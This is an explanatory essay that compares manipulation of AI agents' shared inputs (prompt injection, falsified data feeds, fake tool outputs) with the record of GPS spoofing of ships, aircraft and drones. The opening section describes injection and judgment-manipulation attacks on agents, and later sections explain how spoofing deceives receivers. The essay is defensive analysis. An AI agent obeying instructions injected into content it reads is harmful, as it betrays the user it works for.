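# Manipulation of the shared inputs of AI agents, and the record of satellite navigation spoofing

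## Shared inputs, and how a satellite receiver comes to accept a false position

A shared input is a signal, data feed or other source that many machines read and act on. One example is satellite navigation, in which a receiver works out its position and the time from radio signals sent by satellites. Ships, aircraft, drones and phones depend on the same few systems, including the American GPS and the European Galileo. Market prices, search results and public documents are also shared inputs. Infrastructure-level manipulation means falsifying a shared input, or tampering with the system that delivers it, instead of attacking one machine. This lets an attacker mislead many machines at once without breaking into any of them.

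AI agents are a new class of machine that manipulated inputs could mislead. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that takes in information, decides and acts with little or no human approval of each step. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the American standards agency, similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools for acting on the world. In Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe the agent's work as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. They first object that "the observation layer lacks authentication and integrity", and they list sensor spoofing among the attacks on that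 layer, alongside attacks made of text.

Schneier and Raghavan think the pilots had an easier problem, because radar returns "couldn't lie about physics" whereas text can claim anything. That seems to overstate the difference a little, and they concede that stealth and jamming fooled radar. A navigation receiver also observes something physical, a radio wave, but most civil navigation signals carry no more proof of their origin than a sentence on a web page does. This is the main reason to expect the long public record of false navigation signals to be informative about agents, though how informative is less clear. Some false positions can be detected because they imply impossible movement, such as a ship jumping fifty kilometres in a second, but false documents are not limited in this way.

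### A wrong fact is not an order

Much of the work on agent security concerns prompt injection, and infrastructure-level manipulation is easy to mistake for it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines the indirect form as a model following instructions in outside content that it reads during its ordinary work. This works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the third party's text as one stream of language, with no reliable boundary between them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example in which a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, one of the emails contains an order to forward all files to a stranger, and the agent obeys the email.

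A false shared input misleads an agent without giving it any instructions. Suppose an owner has told an agent to sell a holding if its price drops below 50, and the price feed shows 48 when the market price is 60. The agent sells, as its owner instructed. A filter that scans the feed for hidden instructions won't catch the false price, because the feed contains no instructions.

Qu and colleagues do have a category that comes close, which they call judgment manipulation: material that contains no instruction but still tilts the agent's decision. They define the property an agent needs in order to resist it as

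J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where q is the user's request, d the data the agent must read, δ something an adversary has added to that data, and J the decision that comes out. The equation has to hold for every addition that is "task-irrelevant", meaning that it leaves unchanged the answer a correct reasoner would produce. Their model case is a scientific paper that praises itself to an AI reviewer. The praise changes nothing about the paper's merit, so it should change nothing about the score.

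A false price fits this definition badly. If the correct reasoner sees only the feed, the false price changes the right answer, so the condition does not apply, and the agent may sell the holding and still have integrity under the definition. If the correct reasoner knows the real price, the condition applies, but no agent that reads only the feed could satisfy it. In both cases, better reasoning about the feed does not help, and the agent needs evidence from outside it, such as a second source or some proof of where the price came from.

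Other researchers have also begun to treat false data as a separate threat from injected instructions. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection from an attack in which an adversary compromises the outputs of an agent's tools to build a "fake world" that the agent takes as ground truth. Google DeepMind's list of "AI agent traps", as summarised in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, puts falsified data aimed at networks of agents in a different class from instructions hidden in a page's code. The two can overlap in practice, since one tampered document can carry both a false fact and a hidden instruction. But the defences differ, and navigation receivers offer an unusually pure case of false data because a GPS receiver cannot take instructions in English.

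### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts the time its signal left and data from which a receiver can compute the satellite's position. The receiver subtracts the departure time from the arrival time to get the travel time, then multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Once it has the positions of enough satellites and its distance from each, it can calculate its own position using geometry.

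The difficulty is the receiver's own clock. Satellites carry very good clocks; a receiver has a cheap quartz one, and light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond. A receiver whose clock is wrong by one microsecond therefore gets every distance wrong by about 300 metres, and at one millisecond the error is 300 kilometres. For this reason engineers call the measured distance a pseudorange. In simplified form it obeys

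R = ρ + c·b + ε

where R is the measured range to a satellite, ρ (rho) the true distance, c the speed of light, b the error of the receiver's clock and ε (epsilon) noise. Penn State's *The Pseudorange Equation* unpacks what the short version leaves out: errors in the satellite's predicted orbit and in its clock, delays as the signal crosses the ionosphere and the lower atmosphere, and "multipath", when the signal bounces off something on its way in. The satellites' own broadcasts supply corrections for part of this, though not perfect ones.

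The true distance ρ depends on three unknowns, the receiver's coordinates x, y and z. The clock error b is a fourth, and it is the same in every satellite's equation because the receiver has only one clock. Solving for four unknowns takes four equations, so the receiver needs at least four satellites in view. As Penn State's *The Navigation Solution* points out, a quartz clock is good enough because the receiver solves for the clock's error afresh at every measurement, typically each second or faster. The calculation gives an accurate time as well as a position, and much equipment that never moves uses satellite receivers only as clocks.

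The equations contain square roots, so a receiver cannot solve them in one step. *Code Based Positioning (SPS)* (Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares, 2011) describes the usual method. The receiver starts with a rough guess at its position and compares the ranges expected there with the ranges it measured. It then treats the mismatch as a linear function of the error in the guess, corrects the guess and repeats the process. A few rounds are normally enough, even when the first guess is the centre of the Earth. When more than four satellites are in view, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and the receiver takes the position that best fits all of them. The remaining mismatch is called the residual, and many receivers use a large residual as a warning that one of the signals is faulty.

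A one-dimensional example with two transmitters shows how a receiver can correct for its clock error and still accept a false position or time. The transmitters are 1,000 kilometres apart on a straight line, and the receiver is between them, 400 kilometres from the first, with a clock that is one microsecond off. It measures ranges of 400.3 and 600.3 kilometres. These add up to 0.6 kilometres more than the distance between the transmitters, so each must contain 0.3 kilometres of clock error. The receiver subtracts that and correctly places itself at 400. If false signals then replace the real ones and change the measured ranges to 410.3 and 590.3, the sum is still 1,000.6. The receiver finds the same clock error as before and places itself at 410, with no inconsistency in the calculation to reveal the false position. If the false signals instead add 0.3 kilometres to both of the original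 measured ranges, the computed position stays at 400, but the receiver finds a clock error of two microseconds and sets its time wrongly.

Receivers use signals from more satellites than they need, and the extra signals let them detect a single bad one, because no position fits it together with the others. This check is much weaker against a complete set of false signals, because any place on Earth has a set of ranges that fits it exactly. False signals that are consistent with one another leave no larger a residual than real ones would, so their agreement is not evidence that they are genuine.

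### Why civil signals are open to imitation

Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, attribute the weakness to design. Military GPS signals are deliberately unpredictable, so an outsider cannot produce a convincing copy. Civil signals have no encryption or authentication (cryptographic proof of who issued them), public documents specify their format in full, and even the data they carry is largely predictable. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said in remarks reproduced by the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab that the signals "have a detailed structure, but they don't have defenses against counterfeiting". He added that people had known of the idea for perhaps twenty years.

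The signals were left open for good reason, since this lets any manufacturer build a receiver without asking permission. Some systems have begun to sign their civil signals, but most signals in use are still unsigned.

The signals are also very faint by the time they reach the ground. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the trade body for air traffic control providers, says this extremely low power is why solar activity, faulty equipment nearby or deliberate interference can degrade the signals so easily. Faintness alone would only make the service unreliable, but because the signals also have a public format and no signature, a receiver may lose the real signal and accept a false one.

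### Jamming, spoofing and forged reports

Jamming drowns out the genuine signal and leaves the receiver with no position, while spoofing sends false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, so it calculates a wrong position. According to CANSO, aircraft systems generally detect jamming and often alert the crew, and aviation is fairly resilient to it. No aircraft or air traffic control system now in general use detects spoofing automatically or gives a specific alert. The effects of spoofing may appear immediately or after a delay, and they can outlast the false signal because some aircraft systems do not fully recover for the rest of the flight.

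Someone can also spread a false position without deceiving any satellite receiver, by faking the broadcasts that ships and aircraft make of their own positions. Ships use a radio system called AIS and aircraft use one called ADS-B, so that others nearby, and controllers or coastguards on shore, can see who is where. If a faked broadcast names a real ship, that ship's receiver still works and its crew sees the correct position, but everyone who relies on the broadcasts sees a false one. Bhatti and Humphreys remark that AIS data is easy to manipulate, and for that reason they do not regard it as a trustworthy check on a ship's own position.

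From the shore, a spoofed ship and a forged report can look identical, because both show a vessel where it is not. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches worldwide AIS reports for at least two ships that jump from the same general area, typically some 10 kilometres in radius, to almost exactly the same spot, typically within 10 metres. Receivers that lock on to the same false signal should produce this pattern, whereas a single invented ship would not. The paper does not present a match as proof of spoofing. Around Amsterdam, the same test picks out events that recur daily and may well be faults in the data, and it is not possible to tell the two apart from AIS reports alone.

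### A false position inside a vehicle

A modern aircraft uses its satellite receiver for much more than the moving map. CANSO describes the effects of spoofing system by system. The aircraft's clock timestamps the text messages that pilots exchange with controllers. If spoofing has shifted the clock, the ground system may detect the impossible time and cut the connection, then accept a new log-on and cut the connection again at the next bad timestamp. The map display shifts to the false position. The ADS-B transmitter, which takes no input from any other navigation system, broadcasts that position to controllers and other aircraft, so their screens show the aircraft in the wrong place. Some weather radars use the satellite position to remove ground echoes, and crews have reported that their radar failed to show thunderstorms after spoofing.

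The most worrying effect is on the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground ahead. A false position can trigger a "PULL UP" warning when there is nothing in front of the aircraft. CANSO describes a case from April 2024 in which an aircraft at 1,800 feet, in clear weather and with permission to land, received a ground proximity warning as it turned towards the runway. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published procedure for an abandoned landing stops at 2,000 feet. No other aircraft happened to be above them. Terrain warnings also take priority over collision warnings, so a false position can suppress a real alert about another aircraft.

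Such events are a small part of the total. One air traffic region beside a conflict zone logged 2,653 reports of jamming or spoofing in 2024, which CANSO breaks down by effect. In 513 of them, controllers had to guide the aircraft by radar because it could no longer navigate on its own. There were 32 ground proximity warnings, 24 problems with collision avoidance and nine uncoordinated climbs, one of which brought two aircraft closer together than the rules allow. The figures cover only what crews chose to report and do not separate jamming from spoofing. Still, the usual result seems to have been extra work for pilots and controllers, with occasional real danger.

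Controllers have backup methods for locating aircraft, but some of these also depend on the satellites. One method compares the arrival times of an aircraft's transmissions at several ground stations, and most systems that do this use GPS to synchronise the stations. Some radars stamp their data with GPS time, and their tracks can disappear when the GPS time fails.

Bhatti and Humphreys find that a false satellite position hardly affects a ship's magnetic and gyroscopic compasses. Outside the polar regions, an error of tens of kilometres throws them off by about a degree. The newer satellite compass depends entirely on the satellite signals. Radar still shows true distances to other objects, but if the display relies on satellite data to hold the land still, a false fix makes the coastline appear to slide. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts the wrong position and miscalculates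 how near other ships will pass. The basic autopilot only uses the compass to hold a heading, but a track-keeping system compares the satellite position with the planned route and orders a change of heading whenever the two differ, so a false position can cause the autopilot to move the rudder.

Each of these devices is working correctly with a false input, and so is an agent that sells because of a false price.

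A ship's bridge crew is supposed to catch errors that the equipment misses. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to do so, although no attacker was involved. Shortly after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known point, heading and speed through the water, with no correction for current. The crew did not notice the switch, and by the time the ship neared Nantucket it was 31 kilometres off its track. The officers misidentified one buoy and disregarded the absence of another. They still trusted the displayed position when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and the ship ran aground minutes later.

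After the grounding, manufacturers made the loss of satellite signals more obvious on the bridge, and a second receiver became standard. Both measures address faults, but Bhatti and Humphreys write that "Fraud is different from faults". In a spoofing attack there is no loss of signal to display, and the spare receiver picks up the same false signals as the main one.

### The yacht demonstration of 2013

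In June 2013 Humphreys and two graduate students, Jahshan Bhatti and Ken Pesyna, tested this on the 65-metre yacht *White Rose of Drachs*. Its captain, Andrew Schofield, had invited them aboard for a voyage from Monaco to Rhodes. In international waters about 30 miles off Italy, the team sent false GPS signals to the ship's receivers, gradually making the yacht appear to drift off course as if carried by a current. The crew steered to correct the drift. Each correction returned the yacht's apparent position to the planned track but took the ship itself further from it. UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* reports that the yacht ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the one its crew intended.

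No alarm sounded, and the electronic chart showed steady progress along a straight line while the ship's wake curved. Accounts differ slightly on how much the people aboard could perceive, though in both the instruments gave the crew no reason to doubt the chart. Humphreys said that everyone could feel the ship turn although the chart showed no turn, and Boat International's *GPS ‘spoofing’ threat to superyachts revealed* (2013) repeats this. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reports that the captain and crew, out of sight of land, could not detect the changes of course, even though they knew about the test in advance. Both accounts may be true, but of different stages, since the experiment began subtly and became deliberately crude.

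The demonstration showed that false signals alone can lead an honest and competent crew to steer a real ship off course. The researchers worked aboard the yacht with the captain's consent, so the test provides little evidence of how easily a stranger could do the same from a distance. The ship's Doppler log, which measures speed through the water and is a standard check on a satellite position, was out of order that day, so the researchers assumed a constant speed in their analysis. This probably made little difference. Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through a detector they had designed for the purpose. It missed the subtle stage entirely and caught the crude stage in four of the five timings they tried. They doubt that any detector using the navigation sensors common on ships could have caught the subtle stage before the ship was in a hazardous position, because those sensors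 can't distinguish a slow false drift from a real current.

Checking the radio signal itself looks more promising. In 2014 the team returned to the yacht with a group from Cornell University. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *A Red Team, A Blue Team, and the White Rose* (2014), the Cornell detector correctly identified the attacks, but only after the receiver had moved to the false position and time.

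In 2013 Humphreys regarded the threat as potential. He told Boat International that he knew of no one else with such technology and hoped protection would be on sale within five years. When he and Bhatti wrote up the experiment for a journal, they wrote that there were still no confirmed reports of a malicious attack. By September 2025 six European states had reported to the UN's aviation agency that radio interference had affected almost 123,000 flights, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Interference in European Skies* (2025).

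## What satellite navigation spoofing has done to ships, aircraft and drones

Spoofing went from experiment to regular use within about three years of the yacht demonstration. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, Todd Humphreys says spoofing was first seen outside a test in 2016, when Russia began using it around places Vladimir Putin visited, probably to protect him from drones. In 2017 the tanker *Atria* was anchored off Novorossiysk, on Russia's Black Sea coast, while its receiver showed it 20 nautical miles away at Gelendzhik airport. *Going dark*, a July 2026 briefing by HFW, a law firm that works for shipowners, counts this among the first public incidents.

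Other ships in the Black Sea had the same trouble. Dana Goward, head of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, asked the ship-tracking company Windward to investigate. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Spoofing Patterns Discovered* reports that Windward found two more episodes of mass interference in 2017, each lasting months. The same disruption appeared on many ships in particular areas, which pointed to false satellite signals rather than crews falsifying their own broadcasts. Goward's *Russian GPS spoofing threatens safety of navigation* summarises a later study by the non-profit C4ADS, which found almost 10,000 instances of spoofing over two years on more than 1,300 ships. Most of the ships were in Russian waters, but a substantial number were not.

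### The eastern Mediterranean and the Gulf

In April 2024, tracking maps showed 117 ships at Beirut airport. Scientific American reports that Israel used spoofing heavily that year against missiles from Iran and Hezbollah, and that the false positions also disrupted dating apps and delivery services.

Larger numbers came from the Gulf in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. Windward's *Middle East on the Precipice* gives an average of 972 ships a day affected in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz from 15 to 18 June, excluding ships that suffered only brief interference. Worldwide, Windward recorded more than 12,000 incidents on over 3,000 ships between 13 and 24 June. Most of the Gulf incidents look like spoofing, although Windward calls all of the interference jamming. DredgeWire (2025), reprinting the company's figures, reports that 97% of the Gulf incidents "threw" ships onto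 land, and a jammed receiver has no position to report.

In October 2025 Qatar ordered every vessel in its waters to stop, citing GPS failures, and let commercial ships move again two days later, according to HFW. On 28 February 2026 the United States attacked Iran. Interference affected nearly 1,100 ships within 24 hours and more than 1,650 on 7 March, according to India Shipping News' *GPS Jamming rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* describes ships whose reported positions were displaced onto airports and a nuclear power plant.

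Commercial traffic through the strait almost stopped. It is hard to say how much spoofing contributed, because ships were also under fire. Windward cites a United Nations count of 14 seafarers killed in 46 attacks in the Gulf between January and 11 June. Humphreys thinks an experienced crew soon realises that its own position is wrong, and that the bigger problem is that every ship broadcasts its false position to all the others. The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest and normally carries 130 to 150 ships a day. A captain who sees hundreds of ships circling on the display cannot tell where they really are.

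The false broadcasts also misled people and software far from the strait. Analysts look for pairs of ships meeting at sea because tankers can transfer sanctioned oil that way. Windward counted 3.35 million false meetings created by spoofing after the war began. Such errors can harm a ship without anyone aboard knowing. INTERTANKO, the tanker owners' association, describes a vessel that sailed uneventfully from Mombasa to Kuwait. New charterers then rejected it because a tracking website wrongly showed that it had called at a port in Iran.

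### A survey of 367,000 ships

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) at the Georgia Institute of Technology produced the most fully documented count of maritime spoofing. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, they examined the AIS broadcasts of more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They reasoned that a false signal strong enough to cover a region should shift the reported positions of many ships at once, while a broken transponder or a dishonest crew affects only one.

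Their software first examines each ship alone. It predicts the ship's next position, assuming that a heavy vessel keeps roughly the same speed and heading from one report to the next. A report counts as anomalous if it lies more than 5 kilometres from the predicted position, implies a speed above 60 knots, or puts the ship on land. An episode begins once at least 70% of the reports in a half-hour window are anomalous, and it ends after two hours without an anomalous report. The software then compares ships. For each episode, it draws a line from the last good position before it to the first good position after it, and looks for places where the lines of different ships cross. It marks a persistent zone where these crossings repeatedly cluster.

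The first stage found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, or about 0.7% of those examined. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. Just over half of the affected ships had a single episode, and about 8% had twenty or more. The second stage found 31 zones, which Raymaker and colleagues sorted by strength of evidence:

| Grade | Zones | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated by outside reports | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asian seas |
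| Newly identified, with a distinctive pattern | 9 | Baltic and North Sea, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
| Suggestive only | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers, Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

The 13 and the nine newly identified zones make up the "at least 22" that show strong evidence of spoofing. The two groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. Earlier spoofing in the same region counts as corroboration, so a zone in the western Black Sea gets the top grade although its ships moved in no clear pattern and the activity was short-lived. One of the "new" Baltic zones is centred next to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Winkel and colleagues note that others had already observed interference there in the field. This hardly affects the total, but it means that not all nine zones are discoveries.

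Spoofing is least certain in the zones far from any war. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump at the same time, due north and south or due east and west, some of them across thousands of kilometres. A solar storm that day is an unlikely cause, because it struck at a different hour and storms cause errors of only tens of metres. Raymaker and colleagues found the same jumps in a public American data set, so a glitch in their commercial feed is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They suggest American military testing, based only on the region's history of naval and coastguard operations. The number of ships involved ranges from 13, if only full episodes count, to 1,196, if any single anomalous report does. Winkel and colleagues' software flagged events around Fort Lauderdale in Florida, but they warn that those may be faults in the data.

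Nobody has an independent record of which ships received false signals in those months, so Raymaker and colleagues could not measure how often their method raises a false alarm or misses a real attack. The reviewers who accepted the paper raised this concern. Indirect checks are fairly reassuring. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the software flagged fewer than 1% of ships in every port, and typically fewer than 0.1%. Changing the 5-kilometre threshold to anything from 2 to 10 kilometres left all 31 zones in place, although raising the 70% requirement to 90% left only 17. The affected ships in a typical zone flew 30 different flags, and so many unrelated owners are very unlikely to have falsified their positions in the same way at the same time.

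Raymaker and colleagues call their result a lower bound because their method ignores displacements under 5 kilometres, short episodes and attacks on a single ship. That is right as long as most of the flagged zones are real. The survey counts only crude regional spoofing and could not have found subtler attacks like the yacht demonstration, which moved one vessel by hundreds of metres.

They also argue that such monitoring could give early warning, since their data showed a zone of false positions at Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 war. A single zone that preceded a war is weak evidence that monitoring can predict one, and the paper's coordinates place the zone's centre near Abu Dhabi, some 250 kilometres from the strait. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that spoofing tends to return to the same places, so mariners can prepare for it. The best example is in the Red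 Sea.

### The grounding of *MSC Antonia*

On 10 May 2025 the 304-metre container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals while crossing from Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, and it stayed there for more than five weeks. Many accounts treat this as the clearest case of spoofing ruining a voyage. That view rests on two separate claims, that the ship received false signals and that those signals caused it to run aground.

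False signals very probably reached the ship. The day before, a British-run reporting centre for merchant ships had warned of GPS interference in the Red Sea, with disruptions lasting several hours. The positions the ship broadcast made large jumps, and at one point they placed it some 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The most persuasive evidence comes from Raymaker and colleagues. On 21 January, more than three months earlier, the bulk carrier *Charmous* had appeared to leave its course near Port Sudan and travel in a straight line, and at least 11 other ships nearby did the same at overlapping times. The false tracks in January and the false track of *MSC Antonia* in May share the same latitude to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre, and a fault in one ship's receiver would not reproduce other ships' errors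 from months before.

The second claim, that spoofing caused the grounding, is weaker. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports the conclusion of a captain at the tracking company Pole Star Global who had reviewed the available data. Windward and others reached similar views. But Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the cause, and more than a year later HFW still writes only that the ship "was reported" to have been spoofed. The public analyses rely on tracking data, which record the position the receiver computed but can't show what the officers saw, believed or did.

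This gap matters more because the interference should have been easy to notice. Pole Star's captain called it "unsophisticated", and a crew whose ship appears 80 kilometres inside Saudi Arabia should know that something is wrong. The officers may have followed a false track while it still looked plausible, or they may have stopped trusting the display and then navigated badly without it. Spoofing would have contributed to the grounding either way, but only the first case would resemble what happened on the yacht. The spoofing seems close to certain, and its role in the grounding seems probable.

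A case with no attacker shows that the first possibility is realistic. In May 2022 the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* was passing through the Great Barrier Reef with a local pilot aboard when one of its three GPS units began giving a wrong position, probably because of a faulty antenna. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the error appeared on all the navigation equipment and that neither the pilot nor the crew noticed it, according to gCaptain. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef.

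Other accidents are less clearly linked to interference than their reputation suggests. In June 2025 the very large tanker *Front Eagle* collided with the tanker *Adalynn* off the United Arab Emirates. Safety4Sea (2026), reporting a Royal Institute of Navigation study, lists the collision among those linked to interference. Windward notes that *Front Eagle* had suffered severe interference hours earlier, and that its owner blamed an unspecified navigational error. HFW agrees that the tanker had been spoofed several times but says this played no part in the collision.

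### Counts of affected flights

The figures for aviation are much larger, but they are hard to compare because they count different things. CANSO's figure of 2,653 counts reports that crews chose to file, while the six European states' figure of almost 123,000 counts flights, whether or not the crew filed a report. Both figures combine jamming and spoofing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) put the number of spoofing incidents in 2025 at about 6,000, according to RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an *Aviation Week* article. A quarter of them happened during approach, when an aircraft is low and has the least room for error. RTÉ's *Why planes are getting 'lost' due to GPS spoofing and jamming* reports more than 430,000 incidents in 2024, but this figure includes jamming. That is about 1,175 a day, and the same article gives a range of 700 to 1,350 affected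 flights a day, so an "incident" here probably means roughly one affected flight.

Part of the gap between the two counts must come from unreported incidents. RNTF quotes an unattributed estimate that spoofing happens 50 times as often as reports suggest. Multiplying EASA's figure by 50 would give 300,000 incidents a year. This is the same order of magnitude as the larger count, but the two figures cover different years, areas and kinds of interference, so the agreement could easily be luck. Airlines told *Aviation Week* that nearly every long-haul flight from Europe to the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region now meets some interference. It has become routine for pilots on those routes, which may discourage them from reporting it.

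Incidents are increasing, but it is unclear how fast. RTÉ, citing the airlines' trade association IATA, reports a 67% rise in incidents and an "overall increase" of 193% between 2023 and 2025. Both figures can be correct if the 67% covers only 2024 to 2025, in which case incidents rose by about 75% the year before. RTÉ applies both figures to interference in general, so neither shows how fast spoofing has grown.

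The harm to safety is even harder to determine. RNTF asserts that people have already died because of interference, but it names no case. Most of the documented effects are of the kind CANSO describes.

### Drones over the Baltic states and Finland

Ships and airliners are mostly not the intended targets of spoofing. Much of the spoofing in war zones is aimed at drones and military aircraft, according to RNTF's summary, and it can affect drones exactly as the spoofer intends.

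In 2026 Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states and Finland. They caused damage at Rezekne in eastern Latvia, set off an alert in Helsinki and led to the fall of Latvia's government. Lithuania accused Russia of redirecting the drones deliberately. The other explanation is that they strayed as a side effect of Russian air defence, which sends out false signals to keep drones away from Russian targets, regardless of where they go afterwards.

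A single stray drone fits both explanations. A drone that steers by satellite corrects its course towards its planned route, as the yacht's crew did, so a false position sends it somewhere its operators did not intend. A defender only needs the drone to miss its target. Establishing deliberate redirection would call for drones repeatedly reaching places worth hitting, or evidence from inside the Russian forces. A wreck on foreign soil does not even prove spoofing, since jamming or a malfunction can also send a drone off course.

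The record of spoofing elsewhere makes a side effect the more likely explanation. In the Black Sea and around Israel, defensive signals have for years made ships appear to be on land, with no sign that the ships were the targets. This argument rests on similar cases, so it is weak evidence of the intentions behind any particular flight. Even if the crossings are a side effect, whoever keeps transmitting after the first drones have crossed a border knows that more may follow. Russia could therefore bear responsibility, as Lithuania charges, even if Lithuania is wrong about the aim.

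### Who sends false signals, and at whom

Military defence explains most of the recorded spoofing. Russia seems to have started spoofing to protect its president, Israel used it against missiles, and Humphreys is "quite certain" that Iran is behind the false signals at Hormuz. Windward, however, interprets the Gulf interference of June 2025 as a way for regional powers to threaten shipping without stopping it, which would make the ships the target. The two motives can coexist, since a government protecting its ports from drones may not mind threatening tankers as well.

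Some interference has no hostile purpose. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach in California reported GPS failures by radio within an hour. One large container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, identify an American military test as the most likely source. The Coast Guard publishes a schedule of such tests every month, but Haley and Goward suspect that many mariners did not know about this one. The interference extended over more than 100 miles. Visibility was good, and all the ships reached port safely.

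In sanctions evasion, the crew or owner falsifies the ship's own broadcasts to deceive regulators and commodity-tracking firms, not anyone aboard. Raymaker and colleagues describe the tanker *Hyperion*, which several governments sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. Its broadcasts placed it inland near Vladivostok during voyages to China, while other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual. Broadcasting a false track is safer than switching the transmitter off, because insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships probably falsified their broadcasts, depending again on how strictly they count.

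Few published accounts describe attacks aimed at a particular crew. INTERTANKO reports one apparent attempt, in which a false ship appeared on a vessel's display and moved so that the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions would push the vessel into Iranian waters. The officers realized the ship was false because they found no radar echo and saw nothing through their binoculars. RNTF warns that criminals and terrorists could easily take up spoofing, but this is a forecast.

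Investigators usually attribute spoofing on circumstantial evidence. C4ADS matched the spoofing to Putin's travels. Raymaker and colleagues found that the reported positions of dozens of ships off Gaza jumped to the same spot by an airport in Jordan, and that the bursts coincided with escalations in the fighting. The match with Putin's travels is stronger evidence, because he is in few places and moves often. Over ten weeks of frequent strikes, some bursts would coincide with fighting by chance, and Raymaker and colleagues rightly present the link to air defence as a hypothesis.

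The shape of the false tracks is poor evidence of who is responsible. Near-perfect circles have a reputation as a sign of state operations, partly because they appear so often near Russia and China. Humphreys suspects that they are the default setting of some cheap equipment, in which case they would identify only the equipment used.

Measuring the signals directly gives better evidence. From June to October 2025, a research team took a detector along the Polish coast and up to the sea border with Kaliningrad (GeoGarage, 2025). Satellite positioning off Gdansk was unavailable about 17% of the time in the worst weeks. The interference grew stronger as the team's ship moved out into the bay, and offshore the team also detected strong spoofing. Results like these narrow down where a transmitter can be, but they don't show who ordered the interference or whether they had the ships in the bay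 in mind.

International law does little to discourage spoofing. The treaty behind the International Telecommunication Union forbids harmful interference with navigation signals, but, as Scientific American explains, it leaves armed forces room to interfere when they see a military need, provided they try to limit the damage to others. Most of the ships and airliners harmed in this record were not the intended targets. Being an unlikely target therefore offers little protection to anyone who depends on a shared input, and the operator of the false signal has no reason to stop when bystanders complain.

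### With and without a crew

Crews have prevented much of the harm by recognising that circles over dry land were impossible, looking for the false ship with binoculars and reporting the trouble at Long Beach by radio. HFW advises shipowners that a crew can't expect spoofing to reduce its liability for a collision, because the collision rules require a proper lookout and warn against acting on "scanty information".

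People do not always catch spoofing, however. Georgia Tech (2026) describes research in which mariners found it hard to tell interference from failing equipment. Crews notice a false position most easily when it is absurd, and the pilot and officers of *Rosco Poplar* missed a less obvious one. Modern ships also give a careful crew fewer independent sources to compare. The Royal Institute of Navigation found that radar, radios, the ship's clock and even the speed log often take satellite data that they don't need for their main function, according to Safety4Sea. Distress equipment also depends on satellite data, so a spoofed ship in trouble may send rescuers to the wrong place.

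A drone has no crew to notice that its position is absurd. Software could partly make up for this. The test that Raymaker and colleagues applied from shore, which used limits on speed and a map of land and water, is simple enough to run on board, and it would catch a ship at an airport as surely as a sailor would. But a false position that implies no impossible movement will pass every test the machine can run on the position alone. Catching it requires independent evidence. The officers who exposed the false ship near Iran had such evidence because their radar and eyesight did not depend on the false broadcast. A machine without a crew has it only if its designers gave it another sensor.

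The tracking databases also had no crew who could recognize a false position. Charterers rejected one ship because a tracking website showed a port call in Iran, although the ship's officers knew they had not been there.

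## The shared inputs of software agents, and public cases of their corruption

The charterers who rejected a ship over a port call that never happened relied on a website, not a satellite receiver. Most AI agents also learn about the world from text and numbers that arrive over the internet. These inputs can be corrupted through their content or their delivery. Content is what somebody has published, including news, prices, search results, software documentation, and the listings where agents find tools. When someone corrupts it, the right source supplies a false statement. Delivery depends on the routes data takes between networks, the domain names that stand for numerical addresses, and the clocks computers use to decide whether a message or certificate is still current. Someone who corrupts delivery can make a stranger's statement appear to come from the right source.

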